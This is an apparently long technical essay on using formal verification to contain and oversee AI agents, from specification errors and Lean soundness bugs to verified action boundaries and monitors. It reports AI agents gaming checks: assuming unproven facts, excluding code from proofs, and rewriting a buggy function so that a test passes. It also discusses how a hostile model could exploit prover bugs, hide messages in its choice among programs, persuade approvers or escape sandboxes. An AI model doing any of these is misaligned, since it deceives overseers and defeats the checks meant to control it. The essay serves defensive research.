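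A program can also be right while its specification is wrong. Vempaty and colleagues examined the specifications of 1,316 programs from the second set that had been proved and had passed their tests. One check compiles the postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed every check. For the other 59%, the proof gave less assurance than it seemed to, and users of those programs were relying on the tests without knowing it.

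People also make mistakes when they write specifications. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 work through the benchmark, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

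In 48 of the 80, the person had made a mistake translating the idea into Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing $P \wedge Q$ instead of $P \Rightarrow Q$. For the payment gate, this would turn "if the request fits under the cap, the gate pays it" into "the request fits under the cap and the gate pays it". No gate can meet the second version once somebody asks for 200 pounds. In another 12 problems, Lean grouped operators differently from how the person intended. The remaining errors were mostly misreadings of the English description.

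Trying to prove a program against its specification revealed the flaw in only about half of the flawed entries. The three agents proved programs correct against flawed specifications in 34, 33 and 24 cases, more often when the flaw made the specification weaker. CLEVER's other task, in which the agent writes its own specification from the English description and then tries to prove it equivalent to the reference, exposed most of the errors. A laboratory can copy this by having a second model formalise the requirement without seeing the first specification. Disagreements between the two specifications would also reveal ambiguities in the requirement. Sosso and colleagues found 13 problems whose description had more than one defensible reading.

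Even a proof of equivalence can be empty. With $f$ for a program, $x$ for an input, and $P$ and $Q$ for the two specifications, the theorem in CLEVER has the form

$$\forall f:\ \big(\forall x:\ P(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\forall x:\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

If no program can satisfy either $P$ or $Q$, both sides of the equivalence are false for every $f$, so it holds however different the two specifications are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest also requiring a working program with a proof that it satisfies each specification, which would show that both can be satisfied. Vero, the benchmark of whole repositories, instead lets an agent prove that a specification is wrong.

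### How well models write specifications

Over several attempts, Claude produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the CLEVER problems. That figure probably overstates how well Claude would do on harder work, because the problems are short and the agents judged validity themselves, with Sosso and colleagues inspecting the results.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with no model as judge. It asks models to write a precondition and a postcondition for each of 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It then compiles each specification so that it can run on concrete cases. A good specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid or incorrect ones. Many of the cases to reject come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break each other's solutions.

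In their illustration, a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only that the returned position contain a 20 also accepts 2 and 3, and a test suite containing only correct answers would not reveal that the specification is too weak.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, and many of their specifications did not compile. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only with valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So for nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output. In a safeguard,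 this is the more dangerous kind of error, because a wrong program could pass the verifier.

The failures don't come mainly from misunderstanding the problem. Of the 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification and Agarwal and colleagues could also compare its ordinary code, it had solved 153 in Python. It was also a mediocre reviewer of its own work, approving 49 of the 191 specifications it was shown that compiled but were wrong.

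These models are from early 2026 and had a budget of 2.50 dollars per problem, so newer models with more time would presumably do better. Still, the results agree with Ma and colleagues' audit, in which Claude's specifications for real bug reports were often inadequate. It would be reckless for the laboratory to let N approve a specification, though it could reasonably let N draft one.

### Security software with a prover in charge

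The fullest account of how these gaps appear in practice comes from the German security company secunet. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes how AI agents wrote a large collection of security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The agents, which ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, specifications and proofs, and a tool called GNATprove checked the result. A human supervisor chose among the agents' proposals and gave strategic hints, but wrote no code or proof steps.

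GNATprove breaks its work into *proof obligations*, individual claims that each need a proof. It discharged 49,280 of them, though 5,039 belong to a data structure that a person had written. What they establish varies a good deal across the collection:

| Part of the collection | What the proofs establish | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for the hash functions, AES encryption and one key-exchange function; mostly just freedom from run-time errors for the rest | 34,820 |
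| Client for secure web connections and chat | Freedom from run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Freedom from run-time errors, and correct parsing of messages | 2,696 |
| VPN protocol | Freedom from run-time errors | 2,039 |
| SSH, a protocol for remote login | Freedom from run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map (written by a person) | Correct results | 5,039 |

A program free of run-time errors never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses a value before setting it. Attackers often exploit such errors, so ruling them out is valuable. But a program without them can still compute the wrong result.

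Two of the defects that Philipp reports show this well. In SSH, both ends of a connection derive their encryption keys by hashing several values together. With $K$ for the shared secret, $H$ for a hash of the opening exchange, $X$ for a letter that tells one key from another, and $S$ for the session identifier, the standard and the agent's version were

$$\text{standard: } \text{hash}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, S) \qquad \text{agent: } \text{hash}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, S)$$

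The agent had swapped two fields. GNATprove proved every obligation because none of them specified the order of the fields. The opening exchange also succeeded, since that part of the protocol needs only $H$. The error showed up when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, because the two sides had different keys. If the agent had tested the program only against another copy of the same program, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

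The other defect was in FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method meant to withstand quantum computers. Its different sizes pack different numbers of message bits into each coefficient, but the agent's encoder always packed two, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove again discharged every proof obligation, and the code matched the official test values for the smallest size. Only the test values for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

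Philipp estimates that the approach needed 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand, but this is based on a single comparison, which Philipp calls "illustrative only". A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify a comparable FrodoKEM, while supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including the time for review and for building up the agent's instructions lowers it to about 20. The comparison also covers only proofs that the program has no run-time errors, which is the weaker kind of guarantee, and the encoder bug was in this module. A large saving still seems likely to me, because FrodoKEM, a second key-agreement method and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model costs, but the exact factor is too uncertain to use for budgeting.

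### When the author changes the question

Philipp's agent also reported success without completing a proof. On its first attempt at ML-KEM, another key-agreement method, it couldn't prove some of the required facts, so it told the prover to assume them. The supervisor noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's standing instructions. The agent stopped making such assumptions but then excluded many parts of the code from the proof. An automatic ban on exclusions would not work because some are legitimate, such as those around code that communicates over the network. Preventing improper exclusions therefore still depends on the instructions and on human review.

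The verifier reports no errors after either evasion. A specification can also be too weak by accident, but here the author knows which claim it failed to prove and removes it. Tan saw something close to this in reinforcement learning, where the model learned to seek out underspecified exercises. An agent credited for a clean report has a reason to do the same in ordinary use, even without hostile intent.

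A model can also swap out the program instead of the specification. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by two engineers who work with proof tools, describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately buggy sorting function. Gemini rewrote the function correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported that it passed. If a program is too complicated for a model to verify, the model could likewise verify a simplified copy, producing a valid proof while leaving the bugs in the original.

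The same post gives an example of someone accidentally weakening a question. An engineer wants to prove that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but in her definitions she assumes that the program terminates. Her theorem looks complete as stated, but it doesn't cover the case where the program runs forever.

### What lies in the trusted base

Even when the specification is right and the proof is valid, the guarantee depends on things the proof doesn't cover. Philipp lists several for the SPARK collection. The proofs are about source code, but the machine runs the output of an unverified compiler. Random numbers and network access come through wrappers whose contents GNATprove doesn't examine. The time a calculation takes can leak a secret key, and the team checked for such leaks with measurement tools but did not prove them impossible. The agents also wrote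 many of the tests, so one misreading of a standard could have ended up in both the code and its test.

An experiment from April 2026 gives an idea of how much these outer parts matter. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that for any data $d$ of less than a gigabyte and any compression level $\ell$,

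$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

This theorem would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged, so lean-zip needs its other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format. For the kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent mainly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. It found no memory errors in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs.

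It did find two bugs outside the proofs. The code that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and it used the size given in a file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file with a header giving a size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested an enormous array, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program write far more. Verus catches the same kind of error in the one-byte payment counter, but nobody had verified the runtime.

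This is a good result for verification, but the proofs account for only part of it, because Lean's design already prevents most memory errors in programs written entirely in Lean. Fuzzing of this kind tests for crashes, so it would not have detected a program that produced the wrong output without crashing.

The proof tools also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem, whose genuine formal proof runs to 13 million lines. Lean can establish the result of a calculation in two ways. Its kernel can work through the definitions step by step, or Lean can compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer as an axiom. For one function that cuts a piece out of a string, the two methods disagreed on extreme inputs. The definition gave an empty string, and the compiled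 code gave the whole original string. Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

In this case the kernel worked correctly but accepted a false axiom from the compiler, which becomes part of the trusted base whenever a proof uses compiled evaluation. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the disagreement within five days. An earlier report, *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025), described a similar mismatch in a function for adding up the items of a list.

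Lean's kernel has had flaws too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a fix from 22 July for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel, so the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs was safe. A worse bug came to light six days later. The Lean team's account, which skybrian reposted as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a sequence of numbers. The disproof relied on this second bug, which the team fixed within an hour of receiving a report.

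According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), this second bug could be exploited even under the recommended procedure. The independently written checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who had published the disproof, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

A proof can safely come from anyone only if the checker is correct, and in July 2026 the official one was not. I don't think this defeats the approach, since people can repair a small kernel, and they did so quickly. But a capable and hostile N could try to find the next such bug. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a research agenda for using formal proof to control untrusted AI, concludes that "we need to verify the verifiers". It calls for deliberate attacks on proof tools to look for inconsistent axioms, mismatches between a definition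 and its real behaviour, flaws in the implementation of the logic, and ordinary security holes.

### Closing the gaps

The quickest check is to list what a proof assumes. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that users can accept. Any other entry indicates an unfinished step, compiled evaluation or an axiom that somebody added. The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails this check because its list includes a fourth axiom for the compiled calculation. The editor alone would not reveal the problem, since it displays the same check marks as for a genuine proof. For SPARK, the laboratory could keep a register of permitted assumptions and excluded code, and have a person approve every addition.

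The listing is not enough against an author who wants to deceive. The Lean Language Reference divides proofs into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For that group it recommends a tool called comparator. The engineer writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds N's proof in a sandbox, which isolates hostile code from the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof. Outside the sandbox, it then confirms that N proved the engineer's theorem rather than an easier one, and rechecks every step.

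Comparator can use nanoda as a second checker, but the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, leaves it switched off. After the July bugs, a laboratory should switch it on. As with Metamath's five checkers, the aim is that a single bug shouldn't be enough to get a false proof accepted, though Kumar's double exploit shows that a second checker doesn't guarantee this. The Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers written in Rust, Haskell, C# and other languages on a shared set of tests, so users can see which are dependable. However, external checkers can't confirm proofs that use compiled evaluation.

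All of this protects the step from specification to proof. To find faults in the specification, an engineer can use *negative tests*, which are cases that a good specification has to reject. In one such case for the payment gate, the counter is at 100, and the gate accepts a request for minus 50 and sets the counter to 50. The postconditions in the `int` version allow this, so the test fails and reveals the gap before any money leaves. The engineer can also break the program on purpose, for instance by removing the line that updates the counter. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification is missing something.

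Negative tests, like all tests, cover only the cases someone thinks of. For example, an earlier tool that automatically tested CLEVER's specifications flagged 18 entries, while Sosso and colleagues found 80 by having agents formalise the problems afresh. The Codeforces hacks work well because other people wrote them with a motive to find mistakes. A laboratory could create a similar motive by paying a separate team, or rewarding a different model, for each bad case it finds that the specification accepts.

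Interoperability tests serve a related purpose for programs that follow a shared standard. The engineer connects the program to one that other people wrote and sees whether the two work together, as Philipp did with OpenSSH. These tests help because the other program's developers read the standard for themselves. Philipp suggests going further by having several agents implement the same standard separately and comparing the results. This would take little effort, but agents built on the same model may well misread the same sentence in the same way. A laboratory that designs a gatekeeper for its own use has no independently written program to test it against, so it has to rely more on the other checks.

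The last item on the Lean community's checklist, *Did you prove it?*, is whether the work proves what its author claims. No tool can check this, because the requirement exists only in people's heads or in ordinary prose. A commenter on the research agenda points out that better tools for writing specifications shift this problem elsewhere without removing it. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside the text, so that swapping two fields would cause a proof obligation to fail. Most rules for AI agents don't come from a standards body, so the laboratory will have to write and review its own formal specifications.

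The reviewer can skip the code and the proof, but she has to read the postconditions, the preconditions, the types, every definition they refer to, and the list of assumptions. One practitioner, commenting on the post about theorem provers, says he writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own and not planted by a model. For the payment gate, the reading comes to about seven lines. A good way to read them is to ask how much money could leave the account on a day when every line holds. In the original version the answer is 100 pounds, provided the caller keeps the counter and sends no negative amounts, while in the version with `int` there is no limit.

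## Putting a verified program between an AI and the outside world

The proof of the payment gate covers every possible request, so it holds whichever AI sends the requests. An engineer can extend the same approach to everything an agent does. A language model only produces text, and another program, called an *agentic framework*, reads the text, identifies the requested action and carries it out. If the engineer proves that the framework carries out only permitted actions, she has a guarantee about the agent's effects without proving anything about the neural network.

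Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, develop this idea in detail and apply it to an existing framework. They were inspired by fail-safes in older kinds of engineering. For example, when a nuclear reactor loses active control, gravity drops the control rods into place to stop the chain reaction.

### Modelling the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

They chose PocketFlow, a framework of only about 100 lines of code. In their version, the AI can affect the outside world only by choosing a value of type `Action`, much as the payment gate accepts only amounts of type `nat`. The type lists four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace folder, to call only tools on an approved list, and to take only a fixed number of steps.

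Moon and Varshney represent the AI in Dafny as a method with no body. Dafny has no code to examine, so it must assume that the method could return any `Action` (verification engineers call this *havoc*), and a proof has to cover every case.

The proof then compares two descriptions of the framework. One is an abstract model, simple enough that Dafny can show it obeys the policy whatever the AI does. The other describes the real software in more detail. In an invented example, the company's payment software keeps a ledger of individual payments and sends numbered instructions to a bank, while the abstract model keeps only the day's total. The two states match if the total equals the sum of the payments in the ledger, and a bank instruction for 10 pounds matches the abstract event "paid 10".

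At each step the software is in some state $s$, the AI emits an action $a$, and the software produces a *boundary event* $e$, such as a payment, and moves to a new state $s'$. If the software refuses the request, the event is one that has no effect outside. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ that every step must satisfy. With $M$ marking the abstract model and $I$ the implementation, the engineer has to prove three things:

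1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever two states match and the implementation takes a step on action $a$, the abstract model can take a step on the same $a$ that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
3. For any such pair of steps, if the abstract step obeys its policy $\Pi_M$, the real step obeys the real policy $\Pi_I$.

Suppose the ledger holds payments of 60 and 30, so the total in the abstract model is 90. If the AI asks to pay 20, both the software and the abstract model refuse, and nothing changes. If it asks to pay 10, the software instructs the bank and adds 10 to the ledger, while the abstract model records "paid 10" and raises its total to 100. The states still match, and both are within the cap.

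The theorem says that if the abstract model obeys $\Pi_M$ for every sequence of actions, and the engineer has proved the three conditions, then for every sequence $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ that the AI could emit, and every run of the implementation on that sequence,

$$\forall i \ge 0:\ \Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

The proof takes an arbitrary run of the implementation and builds an abstract run alongside it. The starting states match, and the second condition gives each real step a matching abstract step with the same AI-chosen action. The abstract run satisfies its policy because the abstract model does so for every sequence. The third condition then implies that the implementation's run satisfies its policy too.

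The AI's capability therefore makes no difference to the proof. A more capable AI can choose its actions more cleverly, and it may have read the framework's source code, but at this interface it can only produce a sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence. For the same reason, retraining or replacing the model doesn't invalidate the proof.

The guarantee becomes less useful as the list of actions gets broader. If one of the actions is "run any shell command", the theorem can still be true, but it guarantees almost nothing about what the command does. PocketFlow, with four kinds of action, is a small test, and Moon and Varshney leave open whether the method scales to frameworks with dozens.

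### AI agents as authors of the specification

Earlier AI systems do most of the writing in Moon and Varshney's pipeline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 writes the specification, the abstract model and the proof. When Dafny rejects a proof, a model classifies the failure and tries to repair the proof, but it can change only the proof file.

A model with access to the code may write a specification that just describes what the code already does, including its bugs. To prevent this, the pipeline gives the model that writes the safety property the framework's interface and a template for the property, but none of the implementation. A later step also has access to the implementation, but cannot weaken the property.

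The pipeline also tests for vacuous specifications before the final verification. After checking that the files parse and have consistent types, it removes almost all of the proof's main invariant and empties the lemmas. Dafny must reject this version. If it passes, the specification is too weak. A model then adds a plausible mistake to the proof file, and Dafny must reject that as well.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times in total, on two agents. Every part passed these checks, and Dafny verified each path through the agents in at most 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

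The checks nevertheless missed an empty specification. One of the agents looked up documents and was supposed to open only those on an approved list. The template had a list for recording tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools covered documents too. Without the barrier, the model left the list of tool calls empty, because the agent made none in the template's sense. An empty list satisfies the rule that every recorded tool call must be approved, so the proof succeeded even though nothing restricted which documents the agent could open.

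Moon and Varshney also propose checking that each list in the policy can contain something in at least one reachable state. That check would catch this mistake, but not a policy that leaves out a kind of harm altogether.

### Effects that bypass the interface

The theorem is about boundary events in a model. It applies to a running agent only if effect exclusivity holds for the whole machine, not just for payments. This means that every outside effect the agent can cause must pass through the typed interface and appear in the model as a boundary event.

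Moon and Varshney list several ways this setup can fail. The agent's process may have network access that nobody removed, or it may be able to call Python functions directly. Bugs in the operating system can also let the agent reach the outside world. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in major versions of Linux that let ordinary programs gain full privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had reached outside systems the previous month, even though they were supposed to be isolated.

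Other verified guardrails need the same assumption. The guardrail in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), for example, checks each proposed action with an SMT solver, but its security proof assumes that carrying out an approved action has no side effects outside the model.

An engineer can test effect exclusivity by giving a test program the same permissions as the agent and using it to try to reach the network, the disk and the payment system without going through the interface. Any success is a counterexample. If every attempt fails, that is evidence of effect exclusivity but not proof, because she may have overlooked a route. Moon and Varshney rate their method's guarantee as "universal" and a sandbox's as merely "empirical". That is fair for the theorem, but the theorem assumes effect exclusivity, which in a deployed system depends largely on the sandbox. The agent's actual confinement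 is therefore partly empirical too.

She also has to consider what other programs do with the agent's permitted outputs. Suppose the agent is allowed to write files in its workspace, and a scheduled job runs every script it finds there each night. The agent can then do anything the job can do without leaving its interface. Either the model has to include the job, or somebody has to switch the job off.

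Coding agents raise the hardest version of this problem, because they need a shell and a single shell command can do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) observes what a command does before letting it take effect. It runs each command on a disposable copy of the file system, records its calls to the operating system, and holds back its network requests. It then infers a sequence of simple actions from the record, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows all of them, Tether commits the changes and releases the requests, and otherwise it discards everything.

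Tether also tracks where data came from. In the paper's running example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then repeats the upload command. Copying passes the inventory's "sensitive" label to the report, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. The label persists through any number of intermediate copies. When a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first, which sometimes blocks harmless commands but avoids missing a leak.

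On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack that was in scope, with false positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. Sistla and colleagues treat a run as in scope only if Tether could trace every action. They leave out runs that involved databases or background programs, which Tether can detect and block but not follow in detail. They also leave out attacks that break no rule about data flow, which would presumably include an agent writing a subtly wrong calculation into a file it is allowed to edit.

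Tether makes effect exclusivity more plausible for shell commands, but it has a larger trusted base. Besides Lean, that base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the disposable file system, the network proxy and the code that turns system calls into actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that code by fuzzing but did not prove it correct.

### Policies that a model writes on request

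PocketFlow's policy is the same for every task. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a policy for each agent from a plain-English request, such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with preconditions and postconditions. The model asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. VeriGuard then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a Python verifier. When the agent runs, the function checks each proposed action before it takes effect.

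On a benchmark of attacks against agents, about half to two thirds succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. VeriGuard reduced this to zero for all four models. So did a simpler guardrail in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy, with no generated code or proof. But agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their real tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guardrail.

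Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard intervenes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks when VeriGuard stopped only the offending tool and told the agent to plan again, but 38.1% when it blocked the whole offending action. With the simple guardrail, they completed 40.2%. Formal verification made no measurable difference to security, because earlier stages had already reduced the success rate of attacks to zero. It might still help against attacks that aren't in the benchmark, but these experiments don't show that.

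VeriGuard is also vulnerable to errors by the language model that extracts the verified function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's text. One of the prompts in *VeriGuard* includes an example message to two people, one of whom appears only by name. The sample answer supplies an email address for her that is nowhere in the message. If the guess is wrong, the function correctly checks an address that the agent may not be using. The typed interface avoids this problem if the software is written so that the gate acts on the same value it checks.

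### Requiring a proof with every output

The payment gate can check a request by adding two numbers. But if an AI's output is a program that will later run on inputs nobody has seen, a quick check can't determine whether it is safe. One proposal is to require the AI to attach a proof to each output, and to release the output only if a proof checker accepts the proof. This applies Necula's proof-carrying code to the AI's outputs.

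Quinn Dougherty presented a prototype in *AI Safety Thursdays—Formal Containment*, a public talk. A person states what must be true before and after the program runs, and the AI writes the program in a tiny teaching language, with a proof in Lean. The developers put the extra cost of the proof, relative to the program alone, at a factor of 1.5 to 4.2. The prototype avoids most of the difficulty with effect exclusivity because programs in this limited language can hardly affect the outside world, but a language suited to useful work would bring the difficulty back.

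A correct output could also carry a hidden message. If $k$ different programs meet the specification, an AI can convey up to $\log_2 k$ bits by choosing one of them, so 1,024 acceptable programs would leave room for 10 bits. Supporters therefore suggest requiring a second proof that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This seems impractical for ordinary programs, which can usually be written in countless ways. Limiting how many forms an answer can take is more realistic.

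### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these methods restrict what leaves the AI, but people usually care about the effects it has. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for giving guarantees about those effects. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The evidence might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

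For the payment gate, the world model can be almost empty. The rule "No more than 100 pounds leaves the account today" refers only to what passes through the gate, so the cap holds whatever the recipients do with the money. But to prove that no payment funds a crime, the verifier would need a model of who the recipients are and how they behave.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have audited in full rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They rank specifications in a similar way, from human judges at the low end to a complete statement of everything people want at the high end. Hand-written rules for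 limited properties, like the payment cap, rank somewhere in the middle.

### Harms that resist specification

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves raise one of the main difficulties. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it.

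Proving that an AI won't manipulate people also requires a model of how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities and requiring safety for all of them. That works where the system can tolerate anything people might do, as a power grid can if it is built for the highest possible demand. It doesn't help much with persuasion. If the possibilities include a colleague granting the AI more access after reading a message, no AI that can send messages can be proved safe against this. Leaving that possibility out would mean assuming that messages can't persuade the colleague, which is part of what the proof was meant to establish.

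Supporters usually reply by narrowing the goal to specifying which states a particular system must avoid, rather than specifying human values in general. They see power grids and supply chains as good applications, and many accept that chatbots are a poor one. Some critics are frustrated that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach can work, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show why it matters. The complaint seems justified when someone presents guaranteed safe AI as a complete solution. It is weaker against the narrower programme, since a verified controller for a power grid would be valuable even if it did nothing about manipulation.

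### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Another objection is that the world is too complex for any model to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then a system proved safe for $n$ steps is actually safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

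With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so it makes sense to deploy the system for short periods and verify it again each time, as supporters propose. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is harder. Engineers can estimate it for a bridge or an aircraft from long records, but for an AI doing things nobody has done before, any figure would be largely a guess.

They also argue that an AI would be a serious danger only if it could plan reliably in the real world, in which case good enough world models must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow. A dangerous AI could plan with an opaque model and correct its mistakes as it went along, whereas a guarantee needs a model that people can audit and that errs only on the safe side. The AI's success would show that good predictions are possible, but not that anyone could write them down in such a form.

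Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it helps when people from different organisations have to review the assumptions, but explicit assumptions aren't necessarily good enough to justify the word "guaranteed".

Omohundro defended the physical side of the programme in the comments on Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, that engineers have reliable models built on it, and that people can design new systems to be provably safe. Another commenter objected that the steps from physics to engineering are local approximations, which engineers adjust to fit measurements and protect with wide safety margins. A third commenter agreed with Omohundro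 about the physics but probably shared the doubts about verification. So the disagreement is more about whether anyone can derive a usable model of a particular machine from the laws of physics than about whether those laws are known.

Another comment on the same post shows that the difficulty arises even without physics. A programmer can prove that her own program behaves as she wants. But to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, she would have to describe every way the rest of the internet can break. The commenter thought that judging whether a piece of DNA could harm people would be much harder.

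Supporters answer the DNA example by changing the specification. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else. The proof would then only have to show that every sequence made is on the list, which requires no biology. The gatekeeper would have to be very hard to tamper with, and the guarantee would be only as good as the board's judgement, but people could examine that judgement in advance and at their own pace. The gatekeeper would also block every harmless sequence the board had not yet considered.

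### Which hazards a boundary can exclude

Listing permitted actions instead of predicting outcomes helps much more with some hazards than with others. Suppose the company's agent now pays invoices, manages files and writes to customers and staff. The list below is invented, and every "yes" assumes effect exclusivity.

| Hazard | Can a verified boundary exclude it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more than the daily cap | Yes | The gate adds up the payments |
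| Connecting to an unapproved server | Yes | The gate compares the address with a list |
| Deleting the backups | Yes | The interface has no action for it |
| Sending confidential files to an approved address | Mostly | The gate can track where data came from, with some false alarms |
| Paying a forged invoice below the cap | No, but it limits the loss | The payment looks like any other |
| Crashing a supplier's database with ordinary requests | Only by banning the requests | Nobody has a list of the database's bugs |
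| Deceiving a colleague | No | The deception lies in what the message means |
| Giving a customer bad advice | No | The harm depends on the customer's situation |

Hazards that a boundary cannot exclude can weaken its protection against those it can. For example, the company might let the agent exceed the cap if a manager approves. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents with a verified core in Lean, can enforce such a rule. It checks that an approval exists and ensures that it is used only once, but it doesn't check whether the manager was right to approve. An agent that can talk the manager into approving can therefore get past the cap without violating the specification.

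The company could narrow the interface further by making the agent choose its messages to managers from a menu of eight fixed ones. Each message would then convey at most three bits, which leaves little room for persuasion. But the agent could not explain an unusual invoice, and being able to do so is one of the reasons to use a language model for the job. If the agent is allowed to write freely, something other than the gate has to judge what it writes.

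## Building a small network to watch a training run

People can often tell an honest explanation of an unusual invoice from a misleading one, even though nobody can write the difference into a specification. The laboratory can therefore collect examples of both and train a monitor on them. Similarly, the engineers can usually spot reward hacking when they look at an attempt, but they can't read the millions of attempts N+1 makes during training.

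To build the monitor, developers name the behaviour it should catch, choose its inputs, collect labelled examples and train it on them. They then set its alarm threshold on examples kept out of training, and test it on kinds of misbehaviour that appear in neither set of examples. Model N can do much of the writing and labelling.

### Naming the behaviour and labelling examples

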